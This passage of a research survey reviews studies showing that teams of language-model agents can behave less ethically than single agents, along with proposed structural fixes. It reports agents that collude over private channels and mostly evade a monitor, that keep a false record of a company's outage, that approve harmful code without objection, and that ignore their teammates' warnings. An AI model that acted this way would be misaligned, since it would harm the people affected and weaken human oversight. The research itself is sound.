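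In the main experiments, the separate model's feedback raised a GPT-4o team's score on the 2024 problems from 23.3% to 40.0% (from 7 to 12 of 30 problems). Simply letting the team try again did not help.

These results fit the proxy-aim explanation, but they also fit simpler ones. Agents that follow instructions badly would also duplicate each other's work, and solving a maths problem again is a natural way to check the answer. Feedback that includes corrections would probably help regardless of what caused the mistakes. Ye and colleagues say that their model describes how agents coordinate, not what happens inside them, and that teams of different models may behave differently. Asking an agent what its role is would help. If it answers correctly and still does another agent's job, uncertainty about its role is probably not the cause.

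### Finding the cause of a particular failure

Suppose the sepsis program sends home patients who need treatment, and the fault is in one coder's module. The developers can rerun the coder from just before the mistake and change one thing at a time.

- They can give it the relevant facts that the other agents had. If it now writes a good module, the team had failed to share what it knew.
- If it makes the same mistake, they can show a separate copy of the coder the same text and ask which of two modules would be better for patients. If the copy chooses correctly and the coder still writes the worse one, the coder has a knowing-doing gap. A separate copy is better because the question might remind the coder of the aim and change what it does.
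- They can also set new tasks in which catching sepsis conflicts with another aim the coder might have, such as passing its module's own tests. If it keeps finding skilful ways to pass the tests at the patients' expense, it has probably learned the wrong goal.

A coder that fails all of these checks without favouring any other aim may simply not be good enough at the work.

A language model can test positive for both a knowing-doing gap and a wrong goal, since it may describe the intended goal correctly while pursuing another. The pattern of its mistakes is then the best clue to which problem it has. An agent with the wrong goal should take new and even difficult steps to reach it when circumstances change, while an agent that only fails to use what it knows should fall back on familiar actions. Some cases will remain unclear. For example, the Gemma models kept pressing the best button they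 had found, which could be either a habit or a goal of collecting the highest known payout.

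## Whether teams of aligned language models stay aligned

The most direct way to test whether alignment carries over to a team is to give the same task to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. The difference in their behaviour is the single-versus-team gap. If a shared goal were enough to keep a team aligned, a team of well-behaved agents should follow the developer's specification at least as closely as one of them does alone. It might do better, since its members can catch each other's mistakes.

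Shen and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent on 12 tasks. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents served the client's business goals better than a single agent but followed Anthropic's constitution less closely. With a newer model, the gap nearly closed on most of the tasks and stayed the same on one.

### The twelve tasks

Ten of the tasks are consultancy briefs, in which a simulated client describes a business problem and asks for a proposal. Shen and colleagues based each brief on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one brief, a bank wants to raise its consumer lending profits by 25% within 18 months. The bank mentions that its most profitable customers are often lower-income households and members of certain minority communities, who extend their loans, refinance and pay late fees. This brief is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid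 $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. Another brief, about a car plant, draws on the emissions cheating at Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler.

In the consultancy team, managers, specialists and interns email each other, and the communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and has to simulate a discussion among them before it writes. This makes it less likely that role-playing alone explains a difference between the team and the single agent.

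In the other two tasks, the agents write software. One is to build a news recommender that picks 50 articles from a collection that includes fake news. The list should attract more than five million views and contain less than 5% misinformation. These aims conflict because the researchers gave false articles more views on average. The other is an earlier version of the sepsis task, in which treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager divides the work among coders, who must get each other's approval before they finish a piece.

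Language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on a business scale, taken from a rubric for consulting competitions, and an ethics scale, taken from Claude's constitution. The researchers scored the software without a judge, by running each program on new data and counting the views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases. They ran each consultancy brief 15 times and each software task 50 times, and rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1.

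### What Opus 4.1 did alone and in a team

On the original 7-point scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did across the consultancy briefs. Shen and colleagues report a large reversal on the loan brief, where the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Some of this gap comes from refusals. Single agents refused to write the proposal, or offered something entirely different, more often than teams did, and refusals averaged 6.86 out of 7 for ethics. Teams seldom refused because when some members declined, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, in that a team will tend to refuse less often than a single agent if any willing member can continue.

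When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, a gap of 2.27 points remained, so refusals account for about 22% of the original gap. Single agents that wrote a full proposal still averaged 5.75 for ethics. The gap also appears within individual briefs, so it is not just a result of single agents refusing the worst briefs and keeping the harmless ones. On social media growth, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41, and on painkiller sales the scores were 5.16 and 3.42.

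The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals on a four-level scale, without telling them whether a single agent or a team had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams averaged 0.38 and single agents averaged 0.72. Excluding refusals, the averages were 0.38 and 0.70.

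### How narrow sub-tasks drop a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. They noticed that when a manager divides a task, a constraint that nobody writes into the sub-tasks tends to get lost. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering the ethics. A single agent working from the whole brief always discussed them.

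One run of the news recommender shows how far apart the pieces can drift. The single agent's program ranked each article by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

An article that the program considers certainly false therefore keeps only 30% of its engagement score. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that also promised to minimise misinformation, although it gave the limit as 20% instead of 5%. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest value of

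0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

at the top. If the program is 0.9 confident in both cases, an article with a misinformation score of 1 gets 0.97 and an article with a score of 0.1 gets 0.34, so the false one comes first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's list and 20% of the single agent's. The team's list attracted 4.1 million views and the single agent's 2.7 million.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to how the task was divided, since neither agent could see the other's work and catch the contradiction. It is less clear that any agent was sacrificing accuracy to get more views. The team's formula doesn't include views, and its list attracted more of them only because false articles already had more. The same formula would be sensible in a tool that shows human moderators the most suspicious articles first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the list was for.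 That would be a coordination failure with a harmful result. Shen and colleagues accept that failures of capability can cause failures of alignment.

This run was extreme, but single agents and teams also differed across the 50 runs. Single agents most often combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters (30 runs), while teams mostly relied on a language model alone (37 runs).

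Dividing a task also has a benefit, because several agents explore more approaches than one. In the sepsis task, most single agents asked a language model whether to treat each patient, without giving it any examples, while teams tried a wider range of methods. This variety produced the cheapest and most dangerous programs, but on both the sepsis task and the loan brief it also produced some solutions with a high ethics score and a moderate business score. A real client might prefer these to either extreme.

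### How warnings fail to spread

In the consultancy, some agents noticed the ethical problems and emailed the others about them. Agents busy with their own sub-tasks ignored these emails and left the senders out of later discussions.

On the loan brief, a team proposed to seek customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. Some members had raised concerns, and the team responded in its final proposal with a "Compliance Documentation Framework", a plan to record business reasons for the strategy in case regulators asked. The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 for business and 2.5 for ethics. A single agent given the same brief refused to target vulnerable people and proposed clearer loan terms and help with financial planning. Its proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics.

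Shen and colleagues think helpfulness is part of the cause. Developers train models to accommodate requests, and in a team many of the requests come from other agents. When one agent suggested an unethical strategy, others tended to add a caveat instead of rejecting it, so the proposal ended up with both.

Coders gave in to each other more directly. In one run of the news recommender, the agent writing the evaluation script came up with a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had developed a more balanced method itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each can assume that alignment is someone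 else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues later tested this idea.

These explanations fit the transcripts, but Shen and colleagues didn't test them, for example by writing the missing constraint into every sub-task and measuring how much of the gap disappeared. They did vary the shape of the consultancy, using 90 randomly sampled teams of 3 to 16 agents with different roles and lines of communication. The shape made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more, and adding even a few of them to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in business value. This is mixed evidence for the view that structure matters more than the values of the parts, because putting agents in a team changed their joint behaviour a great deal, but the team's shape mattered far less than its members' instructions about ethics.

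### A newer model and models from another company

Developers might hope that the gap will disappear as individual models improve. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. The gaps were visibly smaller. But a newer model could shrink the gap by behaving better in teams, or it could be more cautious everywhere and leave the gap as it was. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted the equation

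score = constant + β₁ · team + β₂ · newer + β₃ · (team × newer),

with a separate constant for each consultancy brief. Here "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap with Opus 4.1 is then β₁. The upgrade changes a single agent's score by β₂ and a team's by β₂ + β₃, so the gap with Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. If the upgrade closed the gap completely, β₃ would cancel β₁. If it raised single agents and teams equally, β₃ would be zero.

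The table gives the results for ethics.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change for a single agent (β₂) | Extra change for a team (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and the sepsis task, the ethics gap almost disappeared, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. In the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues conclude that better training of individual agents can close the gap but doesn't do so reliably.

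The sepsis result could also be a ceiling effect. Single agents with Opus 4.5 scored close to 1.0 for ethics on this task, and β₂ is only 0.024, so single agents with Opus 4.1 must already have been near the top of the scale. Teams had plenty of room to improve, but single agents had almost none. A model that was more cautious everywhere would therefore raise the teams' scores and barely change the single agents', which is the pattern in the table. The consultancy scores may show a milder ceiling effect. The upgrade helped the teams either way, but the regression can't show that it fixed a problem specific to teamwork.

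Average scores can also hide rare failures. Teams of Opus 4.5 agents still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on the car plant brief and on another about influencing election sentiment.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar in size to Opus 4.1's, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in teams, so its team scores had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and were much more effective alone than in teams. Since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded them with a rubric based on OpenAI's Model Spec. Under this rubric, single agents and teams differed on only some briefs, by 1.4 points on the loan brief and 0.3 on one about valuing an acquisition. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these models were trained to follow the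 Model Spec, so the rubric is only a rough measure of what their developer wanted.

Shen and colleagues narrowed their claim as this evidence came in. In the abstract of an earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, they reported the pattern "across all settings". In the current title they write that teams "can be" less aligned, and in the text they claim only that some realistic tasks produce a gap in some models.

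### Evidence from smaller experiments

Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* (Strange Loop Canon) describes a simulated company whose agents gradually produced a false account of the company's mistake. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering, and risk and compliance. They had to deal with an outage at an important customer, and evidence about the cause arrived gradually. The finance agent wrote that the problem concerned "release timing" and left out a decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent built on that note and didn't mention the decision at all. The operations agent read the engineering note and marked the job as needing only monitoring.

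In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the record. The clock in the billing system ended up stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review. A single agent that went through the same events kept the record accurate. Unlike the agents in Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tests, these agents eventually had all the facts. They failed because each had already committed to an account that suited its role.

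Krishnan had to try several designs before he found one that produced this drift, and his list of those that didn't is at least as informative. The agents stayed honest when

- the scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie about the cause;
- the evidence that the problem was serious was easy to see;
- the correct use of the company's official controls was obvious;
- their instructions told them to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, or mentioned integrity;
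- they could all see the same lasting document.

Because Krishnan kept looking until he found a failure, the experiment shows that such drift can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The list also suggests some easy precautions. A document that everyone could read was enough to make the company act, as he describes it, like a group editing one note.

In a much smaller test, either one Claude Sonnet 4 agent or a team of three looked after ten simulated survivors of a plane crash. Nearly 70% of the single agent's actions involved leading the group, sometimes in an authoritarian way. The teams were more willing to leave decisions to the survivors, such as who should get water first. But they also duplicated work, and in one case teammates contradicted each other about who was still alive. There were only three runs of each setup, and the language model that narrated events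 may have caused the contradiction by giving the agents different accounts. At most, the test suggests that a team can defer to people more than a single agent does but perform worse in other ways.

Private conversations within a team might also cause trouble. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared objective, such as dividing software jobs among themselves as well as possible, and let two of them talk in a channel the others couldn't see. The researchers wanted to know whether the pair would favour themselves without being told to, a behaviour they call unprompted collusion.

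They measured this with regret, here the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If each of the other agents has a regret of 3 points and each agent in the pair has a regret of 1, the advantage is 2.

With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. Another language model read the conversations and scored them for suspicion from 0 to 5, and this score rose by at least one point in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined reward, both counts rose to 15 of 19.

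This is weak evidence that private channels undermine a shared goal. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would still rise for 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. In the unprompted runs, the pair's behaviour had little relation to how well the whole team did. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate. One private message they print includes the line "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which good teammates would write in any channel.

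### How much the comparison can prove

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the business goal conflicts with the ethical one, and in the software tasks no program can meet both. Such tasks may exaggerate the problem, and they don't show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work, where the honest solution is usually also a good one. However, the single agents faced the same conflicts, so the conflicts alone can't explain why the teams resolved them differently. The consultancy briefs also describe temptations that real companies gave in to.

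It is harder to decide which resolution is right. A program that treats every patient misses no sepsis cases and gets a perfect ethics score, although it ignores the cost limit and is useless for deciding whom to treat. Single agents with Opus 4.5 mostly built programs that tended to treat everyone, so a team's lower ethics score can mean that it seriously tried to follow the other half of its instructions. The business rubric is biased in the opposite direction, since it takes marks off a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. Srinivasan and colleagues, who confirm the consultancy gap for Opus 4.1, treat the single agent as the standard because it has information about the whole task. That is reasonable for the loan brief, where a team planned to profit from poor borrowers' repeated refinancing, but more doubtful for the sepsis task, where a hospital might prefer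 a program that takes some account of cost.

Model judges might also reward cautious language or favour proposals that resemble their own writing. Shen and colleagues averaged the grades of seven models from different companies, and also tried a judge without safety training. The software tasks used no judges, and teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored lower for ethics there too. For the consultancy briefs, the human ratings are the best evidence against this kind of bias, but only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were paid members of the public without training in ethics. Their ratings showed a gap of 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 1.74 for the model judges on the same proposals. The direction of the gap therefore seems secure, but its size is uncertain.

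Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Shen and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues as evidence that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but he notes that neither study establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. There are good reasons to think they weren't. The single agent in the news example filled 20% of its list with misinformation when the limit was 5%. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes sloppy work and overselling by current models, chiefly Anthropic's, on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

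The experiments therefore can't prove that perfectly aligned agents would form a misaligned team. Perhaps every agent has the same weakness, such as caring too little about people its instructions don't mention, and a single agent looks better only because the full brief reminds it of them. Researchers could test this by giving an agent working alone one of a team's narrow sub-tasks. If it still dropped the constraint, the cause would be its response to a partial view of the task, and better training of individual agents might fix the problem. If it kept the constraint when working alone and dropped it only after other agents had ignored its emails, the cause would be how the agents interact.

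Shen and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, because they claim only that a model can follow its specification when it does a task alone and stop following it when it does the same task in a team. Developers usually test models one at a time. If they had tested a single Opus 4.1 agent on the loan brief, they would have seen it refuse to exploit poor borrowers and had no warning of what a team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed.

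## Whether reorganising a team restores aligned behaviour

A developer whose team of agents behaves worse than a single agent can try reorganising the team instead of retraining the model. Because the model stays the same, this also tests the view that structure matters more than the values of the individual agents. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with their team of one manager and eight coders, using five Claude models. They then changed how the team worked and measured how much of the gap in behaviour closed. They ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times.

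### Two goals that no program can meet

The researchers used new versions of the sepsis and news tasks. On the sepsis task, agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and the task description said that a missed case was fatal. To catch 95% of cases, a program must treat at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least

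(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

That is well above the $1,000 limit. A program that keeps to the limit can treat at most 14 patients, so its safety score, the share of sepsis cases it catches, can't exceed half even if it chooses perfectly. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

On the news task, the program picks 50 articles from a pool of 45 true and 45 false ones. Even the 50 most-viewed articles attract only 4.3 million views, short of the target of five million, and 72% of them are false, compared with a limit of 5%. The safety score is the share of the picked articles that are true, so it can't exceed 90% for a full list.

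Some of the team changes added safety warnings, which might help any agent, so the researchers also ran a single agent with two extra sentences that made it responsible for the safety of what it built. Their target for a team was a score between this agent's and the ordinary single agent's, with some allowance for chance.

### Whether more capable models close the gap

On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower for safety than a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models.

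Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably restore aligned behaviour. It isn't clearly the cause of the misalignment either, since results from five models on two tasks, which point in opposite directions, can't establish a trend. The practical problem is that a team's behaviour on one task may not predict its behaviour on another. A developer who tested Mythos Preview teams only on the news task would have concluded that they behaved almost as well as a single agent, and would have been badly wrong about the sepsis task.

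The most successful reorganisation raised the Mythos Preview teams' average sepsis score by 84 points. No score can exceed 100%, so the original teams caught at most 16% of cases on average. Treating 14 patients at random would catch about 14%. The budget alone can't explain such a low score, so these teams probably built poor classifiers as well as favouring low costs. The single agent caught at most about 75% on average, also far below the 95% target.

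### Chats, reviewers and safety leads

Some of the changes gave agents more opportunity to talk or to check each other's work:

- In the group chat, the manager posted who was doing what and how the pieces connected, and all nine agents could ask questions or raise problems.
- Under review, a coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it. The researchers tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, review by other coders, and review by the manager.
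- Safety review used the same three arrangements, but reviewers had to consider how each module affected the behaviour and safety of the whole system.

Other changes assigned responsibility for safety or put the safety goal in writing:

- The manager appointed one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file to fix a problem.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and had to fix any safety problem it saw, whichever module the problem came from.
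- Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do about them.
- Before dividing the task, the manager wrote a document specifying what the whole system had to do to be safe, and shared it with every coder.
- The team had both the document and a safety lead.

The table gives the change in the sepsis safety score, in percentage points, compared with the original team. The last column gives the single agent's advantage over that team.

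| Model | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54.2 | +53.5 | +78.9 | +84.2 | +59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.9 | +15.8 | +23.1 | +29.0 | +35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | +7.3 | +37.6 | +36.1 | +34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.3 | +5.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 | +0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6.3 | +10.5 | −0.6 | +10.9 | +4.7 |

Only the document and lead together reliably brought teams into the single-agent range. A lead alone did so with three of the models but was less dependable with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The group chat helped a lot with Mythos Preview and somewhat with Opus 4.7, so more capable models may make better use of chances to coordinate. The ranking was similar at the 10th percentile, the score that the worst tenth of runs fall below.

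None of the forms of review closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to think about safety. Shen and colleagues also report that simple kinds of review did not close it in their experiments. One possible reason is that a reviewer who receives an early module can't run the program, because its other modules don't exist yet.

Making every coder responsible didn't close the gap either, nor did having coders send concerns to the manager. These instructions also mentioned safety, which suggests that the lead's success wasn't due only to mentioning it. When everyone is responsible, each coder can still leave the final test to someone else. Reporting to the manager helps only after a coder has noticed a problem, and a coder who never runs the whole program may not notice one.

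The changes worked less well on the news task. A lead alone raised the average score across the five models by only 1.5 points, but lowered the score of Opus 4.1 teams by almost 6. The document and lead together brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams were still 8 points behind.

On the consultancy briefs, an ethics lead took the place of the safety lead, working outside the normal chain of command with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the ethics lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. There were some gaps with Opus 4.7 and smaller ones with the other models. The analysis left out runs that produced no proposal, including as many as 124 of the 150 runs for a single Sonnet 4.6 agent instructed to put business first, so the comparison gives little information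 about outright refusals.

As in the earlier study, a program can get a perfect sepsis score by treating every patient, and 31% of the runs scored 100%. With the document and lead, Mythos Preview teams scored about 25 points higher than the ordinary single agent, and Sonnet 4.6 teams about 18. Some of that gain may come from treating more patients without sepsis.

### Diffusion of responsibility

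Because a safety lead helped so much on the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to prevent a harm that each would have prevented alone. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied this in 1968 among bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others could. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite wider research on how well-meaning groups let disasters happen, including Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

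Unlike a bystander who hears a cry for help, a coder that works only on its own module may never see a sign that something is wrong. Agents can therefore fail to take responsibility for a harm because none of them discovers it, or because an agent that does discover it leaves it alone when the fault lies in another agent's module.

To measure this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether the agent

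- ran the whole program on real data and looked at the results;
- saw that the program was harming patients, for example by missing many sepsis cases;
- tried to fix the harm;
- said that another agent should fix it;
- argued that it didn't need fixing.

They then checked whether any agent in the run had tested the program, discovered harm or tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams tested the program less often than a single agent did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they found it, even though nine agents have more chances than one to discover a problem. Across the five models, the original teams discovered harm in an average of 27% of sepsis runs. With a safety lead, the Mythos Preview teams' behaviour again looked like that of a single agent.

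The annotating model was given each run's outcome, including the share of sepsis cases missed. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome, and to record a behaviour only if it could quote evidence from the transcript. These rules make invented behaviours less likely, but many passages are ambiguous. If the model labelled ambiguous passages as fixes more often when the program ended up safe, the link between fixing and safety would look stronger than it is. Repeating the annotation without the outcomes would show how much this affects the result.

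### How much of the gap these behaviours explain

If single agents score higher because they test, discover and fix more, then a team that does these things as much as a single agent should get a similar score. Srinivasan and colleagues checked this with a mediation analysis of 1,054 sepsis runs. The analysis measures how much of the score difference between single agents and teams remains after accounting for these behaviours.

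1. They first compared the setups while allowing each model its own average score. A single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the original team.
2. They added whether any agent had tested the whole program. The single agent's advantage fell to 18.4 points.
3. They added whether any agent had discovered harm, and the advantage fell to 16.8 points.
4. They added whether any agent had tried to fix the harm, and it fell to 3.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

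The three behaviours therefore account for

(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 84%

of the single agent's advantage. The largest drop came when the researchers added attempts to fix the harm, although the size of each step can depend on the order.

In the full equation, with T, D and F equal to 1 if any agent tested, discovered harm or tried to fix it, and 0 otherwise, the safety score in percentage points is

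model average + effect of the setup + 9.6T − 17.6D + 35.8F.

The minus sign in front of D makes sense because agents can only discover harm if the program is causing some. Compared with a run where no agent did any of these things, the predicted score is 8 points lower if agents tested the program and found harm but did not try to fix it, and about 28 points higher if they did.

The next table applies the same analysis to the reorganised teams. The advantages are in percentage points over the original team.

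| Setup | Sepsis: advantage | Sepsis: share explained | News: advantage | News: share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 | 16% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 | 13% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 | too small to divide |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 | 1% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 | 23% |

On the sepsis task, the document raised scores without making agents test more or discover more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious when writing their own modules. That would explain why it combines well with a safety lead, who gets the whole program tested and repaired.

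Diffusion of responsibility explains much less of the gap on the news task. None of the shares is statistically significant, and the estimates are precise enough that a lack of data is probably not the reason. Agents rarely discovered the harm. The original teams did so in 7% of runs on average, and Mythos Preview teams never did. Most of the gap must have some other cause, such as decisions inside individual modules. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

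Even the 84% doesn't prove cause and effect. The researchers assigned the setups at random, so they can conclude that adding a safety lead raised the sepsis score, but they didn't assign testing, discovering or fixing. More careful coders might make more fixes and also write better modules, and the analysis would then attribute the effect of their general care to the fixes. A direct test could use an ordinary program to run the finished classifier automatically and send every coder the results. The researchers came close to this when they gave some teams the exact command for running the classifier on the training data, but they left those teams out of the mediation analysis.

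### Why the two studies are hard to line up

Opus 4.1 is the only model that both Srinivasan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues tested. On the news task, the two studies found almost the same gap, about 15 and 14 points. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found a gap of 5 points, while Shen and colleagues had found one of 15.

The results for newer models are more puzzling. Shen and colleagues found that the sepsis gap almost disappeared with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues found a 35-point gap with Opus 4.6. If both had used the same team, this would suggest that Anthropic had solved the problem in one version and reintroduced it in the next.

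But the two studies' teams differed. Coders in the earlier study could communicate only by asking each other for approval, so their team looks more like the later study's team with review by other coders than its original team, which had no approval step. The earlier study also varied the size of its software teams and gave single agents extra steps because they had to do the whole job. It also rescaled its scores, so even the close match on the news task may be partly luck.

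The reversal between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could therefore come from the model, the team or the scoring. Running Opus 4.5 in the later study's team would help separate these explanations. For now, a gap measured in one team design is weak evidence about the same model in another design.

### Errors in teams that do ordinary work

Teams also fail on tasks where safety and profit don't conflict. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in coding, maths and general tasks into 14 types, grouped under poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. "Misalignment" here includes ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification, which needn't involve bad values. The sepsis teams' failure to run the finished program fits the third group. Cemri and colleagues conclude that these failures need more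 sophisticated remedies, which is consistent with the poor results of simple review.

Their list of failures may not cover every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the list comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context.

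More discussion can also create errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Many of the failures appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers, and teams sometimes suppressed a minority that was right. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion does more harm than good. But it suggests one reason a group chat might not help: a coder that raises a concern still has to persuade the others.

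Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and four types of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step simply joined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that could check the work, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion.

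Their most striking figure is that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams but only 4.4 in centralised ones. This is easy to misread. The factor is an estimate, taken from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. On average, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent teams on 37.0%, so the ratio of their failure rates was

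(1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) ≈ 1.18.

The larger factor also did not help to predict success once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency. Their results therefore only modestly support the idea that a central checker stops errors from spreading. The study measured task completion, not ethical behaviour.

The structure of the task mattered more than how the team was organised. Centralised teams did 81% better than single agents at financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the item. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory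 and do the crafting, although only the crafting was necessary. For work like this, a developer would do better to use one agent than to look for a better way to organise several.

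## How to reward each part for its effect on the whole

Besides reorganising a team, developers can change the agents themselves by training them and rewarding each one for what it did for the team. This requires credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result.

The simplest option is to skip credit assignment and reward every agent with the team's score. Then no agent can gain by harming the team. But it is hard for each agent to learn from the score which of its own actions were good, because the score also depends on what all the others did.

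### How teammates drown out an agent's own effect

Suppose each of 101 agents can take a useful action, which adds 1 point to the team's score, or a useless one, which adds nothing. Early in training they all choose at random, so an agent's 100 teammates add 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The agent's own choice changes the score by only 1 point. It would have to try each action about 200 times before that difference stood out clearly from chance. In a team of five, about eight tries of each would be enough. The number of tries needed grows in proportion to the number of teammates.

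Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, call this a poor signal-to-noise ratio and compare it to a problem with stock options. Options give employees a reason to care about the whole company, but they usually work better in small companies because employees in large ones can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

An agent that sees only part of the situation can also draw the wrong conclusion from a reward. If it is waiting in a corridor when an unseen teammate delivers an item, both receive points, and the waiting agent may learn to wait in corridors. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such rewards spurious.

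They also describe a "lazy agent" problem, using the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots produce worse results on average. The weaker player learns to stop shooting, so it never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

Putting one program in charge of both agents doesn't solve this. Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind tried a central learner that received both agents' observations and chose their joint action. In a simple experiment, it learned to use one agent and leave the other idle, because the second agent's early attempts to do something useful got in the first one's way.

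### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA, proposed rewarding agent i with the team's score G minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i).

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Researchers now usually call it the difference reward.

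G(all without i) stays the same whatever agent i does. If the agent changes its action from a to a′ while the others keep theirs, then

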